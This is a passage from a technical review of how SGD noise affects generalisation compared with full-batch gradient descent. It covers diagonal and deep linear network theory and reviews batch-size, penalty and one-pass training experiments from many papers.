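GD also takes finite steps, so it also shrinks the product w₊,ⱼ w₋,ⱼ. Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, extended the theorem to discrete steps and any batch size. They define the gain of coefficient j as

Gainⱼ = ln(α²/α∞,ⱼ²) = −Σₖ ln|1 − aₖ,ⱼ²|

where aₖ,ⱼ is now γ times the mini-batch average of rᵢxᵢⱼ at step k. A small shift in the starting point also enters their formula, but they show that it is negligible for moderate learning rates. For Gaussian inputs, the total gain is proportional to γ/B, so at the same learning rate single-example SGD has a total gain about n times that of GD.

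If the total gain were all that mattered, GD with a larger learning rate could match SGD. But the gain also varies between coefficients. For small α, training approximately minimises

Σⱼ [ ln(1/α) + ½ Gainⱼ ] |βⱼ|

so coefficients with a large gain pay a larger penalty. Even and colleagues observed in their simulations that the first few steps largely determine which coefficients these are. At β = 0 with Gaussian inputs, the average squared gradients can be worked out exactly. The table does this for 50 examples and four non-zero true coefficients of 0.5 each.

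| | Mean squared gradient, non-zero coefficients | Mean squared gradient, zero coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, one example per step | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| GD | 0.275 | 0.020 |

SGD penalises all coefficients to a similar degree, so its effective penalty stays close to the ℓ1 norm. GD penalises exactly the coefficients that should be non-zero, because its gradient on them is almost 14 times larger in mean square. SGD noise helps here because it spreads the gain over all the coefficients.

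With 20 examples, 30 features, 3 non-zero coefficients and α = 0.1, SGD and GD both matched gradient flow at small learning rates. As Even and colleagues raised the learning rate, the test loss of SGD fell and that of GD rose. Both effects were strongest just below the learning rate at which training diverges, a range known as the edge of stability, where the iterates oscillate before they settle. The sparse solution has too much curvature for GD to converge to it, so GD drifts to a flatter solution with smaller coefficients on the relevant features. This is another case where a flatter minimum predicts worse. Even and colleagues prove convergence only at lower learning rates, and they present their account of the oscillations as heuristic.

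*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) describes a related effect, in which large steps make the training loss settle at a positive level. The noise therefore persists, much as label noise does. Under the usual conditions for recovering sparse vectors, the coefficients that are zero in the true solution then decay exponentially.

*Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) qualifies the result for GD by studying the shift that Even and colleagues had set aside. The shift's contribution, the drift, grows roughly with the cube of each scaled gradient, so it accumulates while the gradients keep the same sign and largely cancels once their signs alternate. Depending on its direction, the drift can offset the gain or reinforce it, and GD with a large learning rate can sometimes recover the sparse solution. Noise is also not the only way to correct an uneven gain, since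 Sanyal and colleagues modified GD to redistribute the gain between coefficients and improved sparse recovery in cases where ordinary GD failed.

*The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) instead analyses which minima are stable under each method. For SGD with a large learning rate, stability limits the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients whatever the starting scale, while stability under GD gives a weaker limit. If the features do not have mean zero, stability under either method limits the ℓ1 norm, so the argument may no longer distinguish SGD from GD.

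### Noise and rank in deeper linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several full weight matrices in turn. It can represent only linear functions, but its loss is non-convex. Low-rank solutions are the counterpart of sparse solutions in diagonal networks.

Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion (2024), in *SGD vs GD*, studied networks with two weight matrices. They combined both layers into one matrix M, whose determinant plays the role of the product w₊,ⱼ w₋,ⱼ. Gradient flow keeps det M constant, so if M has full rank at the start, it keeps full rank at every finite time. Stochastic gradient flow with label noise shrinks det M exponentially to zero. For ordinary SGD they obtained

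det M(t) = det M(0) · exp( −γ ∫₀ᵗ tr Σ(s) ds )

where Σ is the covariance of the gradient noise. In a model that can fit the data, tr Σ is proportional to the training loss, so slower training again gives a simpler solution. The evidence on rank is limited, however. A determinant near zero shows only that at least one direction has almost vanished, and det M is zero from the start if the hidden layer is narrower than the input and output dimensions combined.

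Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in $L_2$-regularized linear DNNs*, proved a stronger result for networks with at least three weight matrices and a ridge penalty. The task is matrix completion, which means filling in a matrix from some of its entries. The loss has local minima of different ranks, and plain gradient descent can get stuck at one whose rank is too high. If the learning rate and the penalty are small enough, SGD has a positive probability of jumping to a lower rank and zero probability of jumping back. As in least squares, the ridge penalty keeps the noise from dying out. A jump can happen when SGD happens to draw entries from only a few columns for many steps, while the penalty shrinks the weights for the other columns. Once those weights are small enough, the data gradient is too weak to regrow them.

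Wang and Jacot tested this on a 2 × 2 matrix with one missing entry, which had to be 4 for the matrix to have rank 1. Under SGD with a large learning rate and penalty, a three-layer network jumped to rank 1 after about 2,000 steps. They then lowered both settings so that the network could fit the data. The network recovered the missing entry only when they did this after the jump. On a harder version, where the missing entry was 10, none of five three-layer networks jumped in the first 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did.

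Wang and Jacot note that the average wait for a jump can be "absurdly large" and that their proof relies on sampling with replacement. They also note that SGD continues to lower ranks if it runs for long enough, eventually reaching rank 1 or below even if the true matrix has a higher rank. The noise then causes underfitting, so the benefit depends on stopping at the right time.

### A case where noise mainly changes the timing

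Corlouer and colleagues found little effect of noise on what a deep linear network learns. They trained networks from small initial weights to copy a target matrix. In this setting, gradient flow learns the target's singular values (the strengths of its separate components) one after another, from the largest to the smallest, pausing near a saddle point between them. With two layers, the learned strength a of a component with true strength s follows

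da/dt = 2(s − a)a

so the time needed to learn it is roughly proportional to 1/s.

Corlouer and colleagues derived a matching stochastic equation, assuming that the layers stay balanced and the components do not mix. Without label noise, the noise along a component peaks before the network has fully learned it, at a = s/2 in a two-layer network. The noise then falls to zero, and the component settles at s, exactly as under gradient flow. With label noise, the strength keeps fluctuating around a value close to s.

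In their experiments, which used 12 × 12 weight matrices and a target with singular values 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, SGD learned the components in the same order as GD but usually more slowly. The balance and mixing assumptions held only roughly, but the qualitative predictions were still correct. The predicted timing was less accurate, since SGD took about 200 units of time to learn all the components and the simulated stochastic equation took about 30.

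These results are compatible with those of Pesme and colleagues because the two groups trained on different kinds of data. Corlouer and colleagues used fresh data at every step and inputs with equal variance in all directions, so only one matrix minimises the population risk. Pesme and colleagues had 40 examples for 100 coefficients, which left infinitely many perfect fits, and noise could affect which one training reached.

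### Why the target must be simple

The theorem of Pesme and colleagues shows that noise lowers the effective scale. It does not cover the population risk, which this improves only if the true coefficients are sparse. In the example with x = (2, 1), suppose that new inputs have independent features of variance 1. If the true coefficients are (1, 0), lowering the scale from 1 to 0.1 reduces the excess risk of gradient flow from 0.097 to 0.006. If they are (0.8, 0.4), the same change raises it from 0.00002 to 0.058. Both sets of coefficients fit the training example exactly, so we cannot tell from the training data which case applies.

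For sparse targets the gain can be large. Woodworth and colleagues considered a target with r non-zero coefficients out of d and Gaussian inputs. The solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm generalises well with on the order of r log d examples, while the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm needs on the order of d. Ignoring constants, with r = 5 and d = 10,000, these are 46 and 10,000 examples.

The data must also allow sparse recovery. For deep diagonal networks, *Compressive Sensing* (2026) states this condition as the null space property. Any change to β that leaves all the training predictions the same must have enough of its magnitude on coefficients outside the sparse solution. Because α∞,ⱼ depends on Sⱼⱼ, the noise also penalises features with a larger mean square more heavily, which hurts if those are the relevant ones.

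The effect of noise also depends on the starting scale α. At large α the parameters barely move, and Pesme and colleagues expect SGD and gradient flow to reach the same solution, which they observed in experiments but did not prove. At very small α, gradient flow is already close to the sparse solution. Wang and Jacot describe the effect of SGD in diagonal networks as small unless α is near the transition between these two regimes.

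Noise is not essential even where it helps, because gradient flow reaches the same solution if it starts from α∞. SGD improves on gradient flow from the same starting scale, but not on gradient flow with the best scale for each coefficient. In practice, SGD needs less computation per step and no search for that scale.

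## Experiments on networks trained for many epochs

No formula gives the noise penalty for an ordinary neural network, so researchers train the same network in several ways and compare test accuracy. Small batches usually do better than very large ones, by one to twelve percentage points in the image experiments below. Changing the batch size also changes the number of updates, the matched time and the best learning rate, so noise is not the only possible cause. Full-batch training has matched SGD on a standard image benchmark, but only with a penalty that imitates the average effect of mini-batches.

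### Small batches against large ones

In 2016 Keskar and colleagues reported that large batches led to sharper minima and worse test results than small ones. *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) reviews attempts to close this gap. In 2017 Hoffer and colleagues narrowed it for moderately large batches by adjusting the learning rate, the number of updates and batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using the statistics of each batch. In 2019 Shallue and colleagues found that large batches often still worked if the learning rate was chosen by a search instead of a simple scaling rule. Smith, Elsen and De, among others, still found a gap after extensive searches. In 2020 You and colleagues could not tune full-batch gradient descent to match SGD, even with long training.

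Experiments that fix the number of epochs are hard to interpret. A run of E epochs takes En/B updates, so at a constant learning rate its matched time is

t = En · γ/B

If an experiment fixes E and n, the matched time t is proportional to γ/B, which is also the strength of the noise per unit of time. The experiment therefore cannot increase the noise without also training for a longer matched time.

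A recent experiment has this problem. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, trained a convolutional network with 814,000 parameters on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Each run lasted 80 epochs, with momentum and no explicit regularisation, and every SGD run reached 100% training accuracy. The table gives the average test accuracy over five random seeds. Its values for updates, matched times and noise levels follow from the batch sizes and the learning rate, which falls from its peak along a cosine curve. These values leave out the effect of momentum, which is the same for every run.

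| Batch size | Peak learning rate | Updates | Matched time | Peak γ/B (× 10⁻⁵) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.005 | 125,000 | 313 | 15.6 | 85.52% |
| 64 | 0.0075 | 62,500 | 234 | 11.7 | 85.47% |
| 128 | 0.01 | 31,250 | 156 | 7.8 | 84.72% |
| 256 | 0.02 | 15,600 | 156 | 7.8 | 84.74% |
| 512 | 0.04 | 7,800 | 156 | 7.8 | 84.28% |
| 1,024 | 0.08 | 3,900 | 156 | 7.8 | 84.17% |
| 2,048 | 0.10 | 2,000 | 98 | 4.9 | 83.27% |

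Between batch sizes of 128 and 1,024, the learning rate grows in proportion to the batch size, so the matched time and the noise per unit of time stay the same. Accuracy falls by only 0.55 points over this range, probably because the steps are larger and fewer. The other 1.7 points of the gap come from the two ends of the table, where noise and matched time change together. Johannsen set the learning rates by rule instead of tuning them for each batch size, which could also explain part of the gap. Replacing SGD with Adam at a batch size of 128 raised accuracy by 0.75 points, about as much as reducing the batch size from 128 to 32.

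Johannsen also ran full-batch gradient descent, which scored 32.71% on the test data, and took this as evidence that noise plays a critical role. But that run reached only 36.7% accuracy on the training data, so it had not fitted the data. It used a subset of 5,000 images and a learning rate of 0.001. Its 80 epochs were only 80 updates, which gives a matched time of at most 0.08, compared with 313 for the smallest batch. Training had barely begun, so the result is not evidence about how noise affects generalisation.

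In the same study, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was 0.19 after training with batches of 32 and 2.24 after training with batches of 1,024. The flatter solution had higher test accuracy, by 1.61 points. This agrees with the 2016 report, but the two runs also differed in matched time and noise, so the comparison does not show that flatness caused the improvement.

A full-batch run is more informative when it fits its training data. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained a fully connected network to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9, using images coloured so that colour alone predicted the right class 90% of the time. Full-batch and mini-batch training both reached 100% training accuracy and near-zero training loss. On test images with the same link between colour and class, the full-batch network scored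 97.10%, while the network trained with batches of 128 scored 98.06% and so made a third fewer errors.

Li and colleagues also examined the gradient of the network's output for each image. After full-batch training, these gradients still grouped the images by colour, while after mini-batch training they grouped them by digit. Smaller batches also reduced the network's reliance on colour. This effect has no counterpart in least squares. Li and colleagues explain it with a model in which each training example strengthens either a part of the network that detects colour or a part that detects digits. In the model, every example ends up strengthening the colour part under full-batch training and the digit part under mini-batch training. Their proof assumes that the two parts are separate from early in training. Training accuracy was equal, so underfitting does not explain the difference, but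 a difference in matched time or in how well the learning rate suited each batch size still could.

### A task on which mini-batches made no difference

Experimenters can separate the effect of noise from that of training time by giving every run the same number of updates. Elser and Lal (2026) did this in *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, on a task with a simple exact solution. Their training data came from a random five-layer logic circuit that maps 32 bits to 32 bits. Each gate copies one bit or outputs the majority of three. They trained a standard network on 256 examples for one million updates from each of five starting points, using AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights. The table gives the median share of output bits predicted correctly on new inputs. Guessing would score about 50%.

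| Batch size | Reshuffled every epoch | Same order every epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 74.53% | 74.34% |
| 32 | 73.65% | 73.85% |
| 64 | 73.93% | 73.97% |
| 128 | 73.87% | 73.86% |
| 256 (full batch) | 74.32% | 74.32% |

Median training accuracy was 100% at every batch size, and test scores differed by less than one point with no trend. The networks almost never predicted a whole 32-bit output correctly. Elser and Lal's own method, which searches for weights that satisfy a set of logical constraints rather than following a gradient, approached 100% on this kind of data with 256 examples or more. The examples contained enough information to recover the circuit, but gradient training did not recover it, with or without noise. In diagonal linear networks, noise helped when the true solution was sparse. The true solution here is also sparse, because each gate uses at most three inputs, so a sparse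 solution is not enough for noise to help.

The experiment used one small task and AdamW, so the result may not carry over to plain SGD. The comparison does remove the main weakness of experiments with a fixed number of epochs, because the full-batch runs had as many updates as the runs with batches of 16. This required 16 times as many gradient evaluations.

### Replacing the noise with a penalty

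If SGD noise helps through its average effect on the training path, full-batch training should do as well once that effect is added explicitly. Geiping and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their SGD baseline used batches of 128 for 300 epochs, with momentum, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and data augmentation (random flips and crops of the images). It reached 95.70% accuracy on held-out images. Using the whole training set in every step, with the other settings unchanged, reduced accuracy to 75.42%.

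That gap of 20 points is weak evidence about noise. The learning rates of the SGD run add up to a matched time of 5,850, and those of the full-batch run to 15. Geiping and colleagues changed the full-batch recipe in stages:

| Training | Updates | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training with a higher learning rate | 3,000 | 87.36% |
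| The same, with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same, with the penalty on smaller blocks of images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Longer training raised the matched time to about 730, still only an eighth of SGD's. Gradient clipping then shortened any gradient longer than 0.25. Without clipping, full-batch training with large steps is unstable, and the training loss repeatedly jumps before recovering. With it, the full-batch run reached a training loss similar to SGD's, but its error on held-out images was still about 6%, against about 4% for SGD. Underfitting therefore explains most of the original gap but not the remaining two percentage points.

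The gradient penalty closed the remaining accuracy gap with SGD. Geiping and colleagues divided the training images into fixed blocks and penalised the average squared norm of the gradient on each block, which is the extra term in the modified loss for reshuffled SGD. At an unchanged learning rate, the penalty raised accuracy to 94.70% with blocks of 128 images and to 94.97% with blocks of 32. Doubling the learning rate raised these figures to 95.54% and 95.68%, but did not help without the penalty. Adding the same penalty to SGD changed accuracy from 95.70% to 95.81%, which is within the variation between runs. If the penalty were a good regulariser unrelated to mini-batches, SGD should have gained from it too.

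The full-batch runs in the table still used random flips and crops. To remove this last source of randomness, Geiping and colleagues made ten augmented copies of every image before training and kept them fixed. On this enlarged set, full-batch training reached 95.11% and SGD reached 95.20%. The full-batch run used 1.5 billion single-image gradients, or roughly twice that with the extra pass for the penalty, while the SGD baseline used 15 million.

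Randomness is therefore not necessary for accuracy above 95% on this benchmark. The same recipe, without new tuning, also beat SGD by 0.3 to 0.4 points on three larger image networks, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121. On VGG-16, it scored 0.5 points below SGD after one adjustment to the clipping.

The experiment does not show that SGD noise has no effect. Full-batch training with the penalty caught up with SGD, but the penalty depends on how much the gradient varies between blocks of images, and the same variation makes SGD noisy. The theory of the modified loss would lead one to expect this result, although the learning rates are far above those for which the theory holds. The experiment also does not compare SGD with gradient flow, because the full-batch runs took large steps.

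SGD can also work without random order. Geiping and colleagues ran mini-batch training with the same batches in the same order every epoch, and it reached 95.25% accuracy. They attribute the small drop in accuracy compared with random order to batch normalisation, because the gap between fixed and random order almost disappeared (94.44% against 94.55%) when they used normalisation that does not depend on the batch. Mini-batches are useful in this experiment because each step follows the gradient of only part of the data, whether or not that part is chosen at random.

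Tuning affects these comparisons as much as noise does. Without data augmentation, the modified full-batch recipe reached 89.17% accuracy, compared with 84.32% for SGD at its default settings. After Geiping and colleagues retuned SGD for these conditions, its accuracy rose by almost six points to 90.07%, overtaking the full-batch recipe.

### Which penalty works

Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, tested several penalties on four image data sets. They trained ResNet-18 with batches of 128 and of 5,120, using the large batch as a practical substitute for the full training set. They tuned the learning rate for each method and the strength of each penalty. To compute the penalties, they split each large batch into micro-batches of 128 images. The table gives test accuracy averaged over two or three starting points.

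| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch | 92.33% | 71.01% | 39.64% | 93.69% |
| Large batch | 90.00% | 66.45% | 27.71% | 90.37% |
| Large batch, gradient-norm penalty | 91.98% | 70.22% | 37.78% | 92.77% |
| Large batch, Fisher-trace penalty | 91.79% | 71.19% | 40.25% | 93.72% |
| Large batch, average-Jacobian penalty | 90.41% | 65.95% | 22.86% | 91.76% |

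The gradient-norm penalty, which Geiping and colleagues used, recovered between 72% and 85% of the gap. The Fisher-trace penalty is calculated the same way, but with labels drawn from the network's predictions instead of the true labels. It recovered the whole gap on three data sets and 77% of it on CIFAR-10.

The Jacobian penalties, of which the table shows one, limit how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. They treat all classes and examples equally or weight them at random. They seemed to help a little on CIFAR-10 but did not help on CIFAR-100, and the equal-weight version reduced accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet. Limiting the network's overall sensitivity was therefore not enough. The penalties that worked emphasised the examples and classes where the network's predictions were wrong or uncertain. Novack and colleagues warn that findings on CIFAR-10 often do not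 hold on other data sets, which matters because much of the evidence in this debate comes from CIFAR-10.

The benefit of the two successful penalties disappeared as the micro-batches grew towards the size of the full batch, as the modified loss predicts, because the part of its penalty that comes from batching shrinks as the batches grow. These results are good evidence that a penalty on mini-batch gradients can substitute for small batches, but weaker evidence that SGD works through the same mechanism. The networks that generalised well usually had micro-batch gradient norms that followed those of small-batch SGD during training, but Novack and colleagues found that this match was not always necessary.

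### Adding noise to full-batch training

The reverse experiment adds noise to full-batch training. Geiping and colleagues found that simple noise did not match SGD's accuracy. In the 300-update setting, where noiseless full-batch training scored 75.42%, additive noise lowered accuracy to 61.41% and multiplicative noise raised it only to 79.25%, 16 points below SGD.

Noise built from the gradients of individual examples does much better. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD*, observed that a mini-batch gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of all training examples, with weight 1/B for examples in the batch and zero for the rest. Other random weights with the same mean, 1/n, and the same covariance give noise with the same covariance as SGD noise but a different distribution. The method takes little compute because it multiplies each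 example's loss by its random weight and then computes a single gradient.

The substitute weights can be very different from those of a real mini-batch. To imitate batches of 128 from 50,000 examples with Gaussian weights, each weight needs a standard deviation about 20 times its mean. About 48% of the weights are then negative, so each step pushes the loss up on nearly half of the examples.

Wu and colleagues compared SGD with four such kinds of noise. They trained a small convolutional network on 1,000 FashionMNIST images of clothing, a VGG-11 network on 25,000 SVHN images of house numbers, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without augmentation or weight decay. Every kind of noise led to test accuracy similar to SGD's, and the Gaussian kinds converged faster. They also proved that, in one-pass linear regression with averaged parameters, a large batch with suitable random weights has the same error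 bound as a small batch. This fits the exact theory for least squares, in which only the covariance of the noise affects the expected risk.

Wu and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which networks generalised much worse when the noise had the right strength for each parameter but was uncorrelated across parameters. Correlations between parameters come from the gradients of the individual examples, so noise without them pushes the network in directions that no training example would.

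Wu and colleagues also added their noise to large-batch SGD. On ResNet-18 with the usual augmentation and weight decay, large-batch SGD matched small-batch SGD when the noise was added and did worse without it. They chose the noise strength that performed best, so the noisy runs had one more tuned setting than the plain ones. The result still directly supports noise as a cause, because they changed the noise itself and not just the batch size. It does not show whether noise is the only way to close the gap, and the penalty experiments suggest that it is not.

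Lan, Schäfer and Liu (December 2025), in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*, suggested why noise that depends on the data should help. The bootstrap estimates how much a result would change with new data by resampling the existing data. Lan and colleagues argue that mini-batches do something similar. Where gradients vary between batches, the solution probably depends on which examples happened to be in the training set, and SGD noise pushes the parameters away from such solutions.

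They illustrated this with loss functions of two parameters. Their population was 30 functions that all had a minimum at (7, 7), and each had one more minimum or maximum at one of eight other points. Each training set was 30 functions drawn at random from this population with replacement, so by chance the averaged training loss could have a deep minimum where the population loss did not. They ran gradient descent, SGD, and gradient descent with added Gaussian noise from 100 starting points, with the same settings for all three. The average test loss was 5.33 for SGD and above 10 for each of the other two. In one training set the false minimum was deeper and wider than the true one, so a preference for flat minima would have favoured it, but SGD still settled at the true one because all the functions had a minimum there.

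The experiment cleanly separates the effect of data-dependent noise from that of plain Gaussian noise, but its design favours SGD. All the functions share the good minimum, so the population loss is low at the point where they agree. Real training sets may not have this property. SGD also failed from some starting points.

Lan and colleagues' experiments on actual networks include no full-batch runs, so they do not compare SGD with gradient flow. Instead, they test the effect of adding explicit penalties on gradient variability to SGD. In a diagonal linear network with 40 training examples and 100 features, adding a second penalty lowered the best test loss by 14% compared with the first penalty alone. In a convolutional network trained on FashionMNIST for 400 epochs with batches of 32, a simplified version of the second penalty gave a lower test loss than SGD with tuned weight decay, although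 training took 2.2 times as long. If controlling gradient variability improves generalisation, these results suggest that SGD's own noise does not control it fully.

### The scale of the starting weights

All of these experiments start from conventional initial weights, and the effect of noise can depend on that choice. In *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning* (2023), Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart found that noise can help or hurt, depending on whether the network learns features or stays in the lazy regime. Similarly, in the theory of diagonal linear networks, noise has little effect when the initial scale is large. Comparing batch sizes at a single initial scale can therefore miss a benefit or harm that would appear at another.

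The scale of the initial weights alone can also determine whether SGD seems to have any useful bias. In 2023 Chiang and colleagues argued that SGD has little useful bias. They drew network weights at random, kept only the networks that classified every training example correctly, and found that these did about as well on test data as networks trained by SGD. On this view, good test performance comes mostly from the architecture.

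In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison and traced the result to the initial weights. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, and collected 2,000 networks by each method. A random guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of fitting 16 binary labels, so random guessing works only for very small training sets.

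| Networks that fit all 16 images | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | 82.8% |
| SGD from weights between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues used | 83.6% |
| SGD from standard initial weights | 96.3% |

With the larger initial weights, the network's outputs are so large that the loss is almost zero as soon as the training images are classified correctly. The gradient then nearly vanishes and training stops, with the images still close to the decision boundary. With standard initial weights, SGD continues and widens the margin between the images and the boundary. The scale of the weights does not matter for randomly drawn networks, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number leaves the predicted classes unchanged.

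Trained networks thus generalise much better than typical networks that fit the same data. The experiment measures the bias of the whole training procedure, and noise is only one part of that procedure. Every SGD run used batches of two of the 16 training images, with no full-batch run for comparison, so gradient descent without noise might have done equally well. Peleg and Hein's explanation, that longer training widens the margin, does not require noise.

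Peleg and Hein also varied network size. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but extra width made little difference to randomly drawn ones, so the benefit of width came from the training. Extra depth made both kinds generalise worse by similar amounts, which they attribute to the architecture.

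## Training on fresh data at every step

One-pass SGD descends the population risk and has no fixed training set to overfit, so lowering the loss on new data is purely an optimisation problem. Many large language models are trained in roughly this way. If SGD noise helps only by limiting overfitting, its benefit should disappear in this setting, but small batches should still help if the noise leads networks to better regions of a non-convex loss.

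Regularisation can help even with fresh data, so whether SGD noise helps has to be tested. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) found that a small weight decay lowered the test loss of an image network in one-pass training, but they found no such benefit from SGD noise.

### One pass and many passes compared

Vyas and colleagues trained three networks, each on a large data set and on a small part of it.

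| Network | Large data set | Small data set | Optimiser and learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-5M, 5 million synthetic images, one pass | 50,000 images | SGD with momentum, 0.025 |
| ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet photographs, 10 epochs | 128,000 images | AdamW, 0.0001 with cosine decay |
| GPT-2-small, 124 million parameters | C4, a collection of web text, one pass | About 100 million tokens | Adam, 0.0006 |

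ImageNet is too small for a long single pass, so the ten epochs with random crops and flips only imitate fresh data.

Within each setting, they varied the batch size, held the learning rate fixed and compared test performance after the same number of steps, averaging at least four runs. At any step, the ResNet-18 runs therefore have the same matched time and differ only in their noise. With Adam and AdamW, the effect of noise is harder to separate from the effect of training time, because noise also changes the size of the steps.

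On the small data sets, large batches lowered the test loss faster at first but stalled at a higher loss than small batches. On C4, small batches did better even when comparing each run at its best stopping point. On the large data sets, the larger batch did better at every stage of training. When Vyas and colleagues plotted the CIFAR-5M results against the number of examples seen, larger batches did worse, with fresh or reused data, because they take fewer steps per example.

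The results on reused data are better evidence that noise helps than most batch-size experiments, because they compare batch sizes after the same number of steps at the same learning rate, and so at the same gradient-flow time. But each network was trained at only one learning rate, which may suit some batch sizes better than others. This matters less for the fresh-data results, because large batches usually allow higher learning rates, so tuning would more likely have widened their lead than reversed it.

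### The golden path

Low noise could improve training on fresh data in two ways. It could lead to a different and better region of the loss, which Vyas and colleagues call a "fork in the road". Or all runs could follow nearly the same route, with noise disturbing the small-batch runs. They call this route the "golden path" and hypothesise that, in natural one-pass settings, SGD takes noisy steps along the path that noiseless gradient descent would follow on the population risk.

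To tell the two apart, they lowered the noise midway. They trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 and, after 2,880 steps (60% of the run), switched to batches of 512. The loss dropped sharply, then followed the curve of a run that used batches of 512 throughout, shifted to the right. The early noise had slowed progress somewhat but had not led the network to a worse region. In the reverse experiment, switching from 512 to 64 after 960 steps raised the loss at once, after which it followed a shifted version of the small-batch curve. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5M behaved similarly.

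Two networks can have the same loss and still make different predictions, so Vyas and colleagues also compared the outputs of networks at equal loss. They measured the total variation distance between two networks' predicted probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, and averaged it over the test inputs. After the switch, the distance between the formerly noisy network and a low-noise network was nearly the same as that between two low-noise networks trained from different random seeds. Without the switch, the distance stayed larger.

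Different seeds are a lenient standard, because networks that start from different weights already disagree on many inputs. Vyas and colleagues therefore repeated the CIFAR-5M test with all runs starting from the same weights, so that only the random batches could cause disagreement, and got the same result.

Several findings would count against the hypothesis:

- a small-batch run that reached a lower loss than a large-batch run after the same number of steps on fresh data;
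- a loss curve that stayed on a different course long after the noise had dropped;
- outputs that remained further from those of low-noise networks than such networks are from one another.

The hypothesis fails in some constructed problems, where noise lets SGD escape a sharp minimum that traps gradient descent. Vyas and colleagues report that it also fails for networks trained on reused data. They do not expect the parameters themselves to match, partly because different parameters can give the same function.

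For a quadratic loss with constant Gaussian noise, they prove that the average path of SGD follows gradient descent exactly, by the same argument as for least squares. The proof does not extend to networks, where the scatter of runs around their average shifts the average path. The modified loss for reshuffled SGD predicts such a shift even within one epoch. The experiments suggest that the shift is too small to see in the networks' outputs, at least at these settings. The experiments do not test gradient flow, since the low-noise runs used batches of 512 or 1,024 and ordinary learning rates, so any benefit of finite steps would be present in all the runs.

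### Later evidence from language models

More recent work on language-model pretraining is mostly about choosing the batch size, but its results are relevant to the golden path. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) compared a run whose batch size grew during pretraining with runs that kept a small or a large batch throughout. The growing-batch run finished pretraining with a loss 0.0166 below that of the small-batch run, and the difference narrowed to 0.0053 after a further stage that lowered the learning rate to zero. The growing-batch run took 43% fewer steps than the small-batch run.

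This fits the golden path hypothesis. A falling learning rate removes the noise from every run, so the gap should shrink if noise at the time of measurement caused much of it. The large-batch run ended with the highest loss, but it took 75% fewer steps than the small-batch run, so the result does not show that it lacked useful noise.

*Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) models pretraining with gradient noise whose variance grows as the parameters move away from their starting values. Small batches are therefore accurate enough early on, but later steps need larger ones. A schedule based on this model improved on both small and large fixed batches when training OLMo2 language models on C4. In this account, noise hinders optimisation, and larger batches reduce it but use more data per step.

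*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) gives a similar explanation for the advantage of small batches when the amount of data is fixed. Its toy problem multiplies the true gradient by a random factor with mean 1, which varies much more for small batches. The small-batch method takes more and shorter steps, while the large-batch method must take long steps, which oscillate along the steep direction unless momentum damps them.

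These results support the view that noise has a computational role, but they test the golden path less directly than the switching experiment does, because the runs differ in both batch size and number of steps. Corlouer and colleagues call for work on when the golden path holds, because in those cases theorists could study gradient flow alone.

### How long reused data behaves like fresh data

Most image networks train on reused data, so the golden path matters for them only if reuse changes little. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, tested this by training each network twice. In the "Real World" the network reuses n examples. In the "Ideal World" it trains with the same settings for the same number of steps, but every batch is new. They split the test error into

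test error (Real) = test error (Ideal) + bootstrap error

"The Deep Bootstrap Framework" takes its name from the statistical bootstrap, because reused data stand in for fresh data. The paper claims that in realistic image classification the bootstrap error, which is the gap in test error between training on reused data (the Real World) and training on fresh data, stays small until the Real World training error falls to about 1%. It measures test error as one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and the gap was often smaller on this measure than for ordinary classification error.

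Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks on images from CIFAR-5M, which were generated by a diffusion model and labelled by a classifier with 98.5% accuracy. Real World training used 50,000 images for 100 epochs, and Ideal World training used 5 million images for one epoch. The two gave similar final test errors for standard networks at learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. For 500 randomly chosen convolutional architectures, the errors were often within three percentage points of each other. They conclude that a network that learns quickly from fresh data will usually generalise well from reused data.

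This does not settle how noise affects training on reused data. Both worlds use noisy batches, and a gap of three points is as large as many of the batch-size effects measured in image experiments. Vyas and colleagues found that their runs on reused data followed the fresh-data runs at first, then levelled off at a loss that depended on the batch size. The benefit of noise therefore appeared in the bootstrap error.

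### The streaming limit of homogenized SGD

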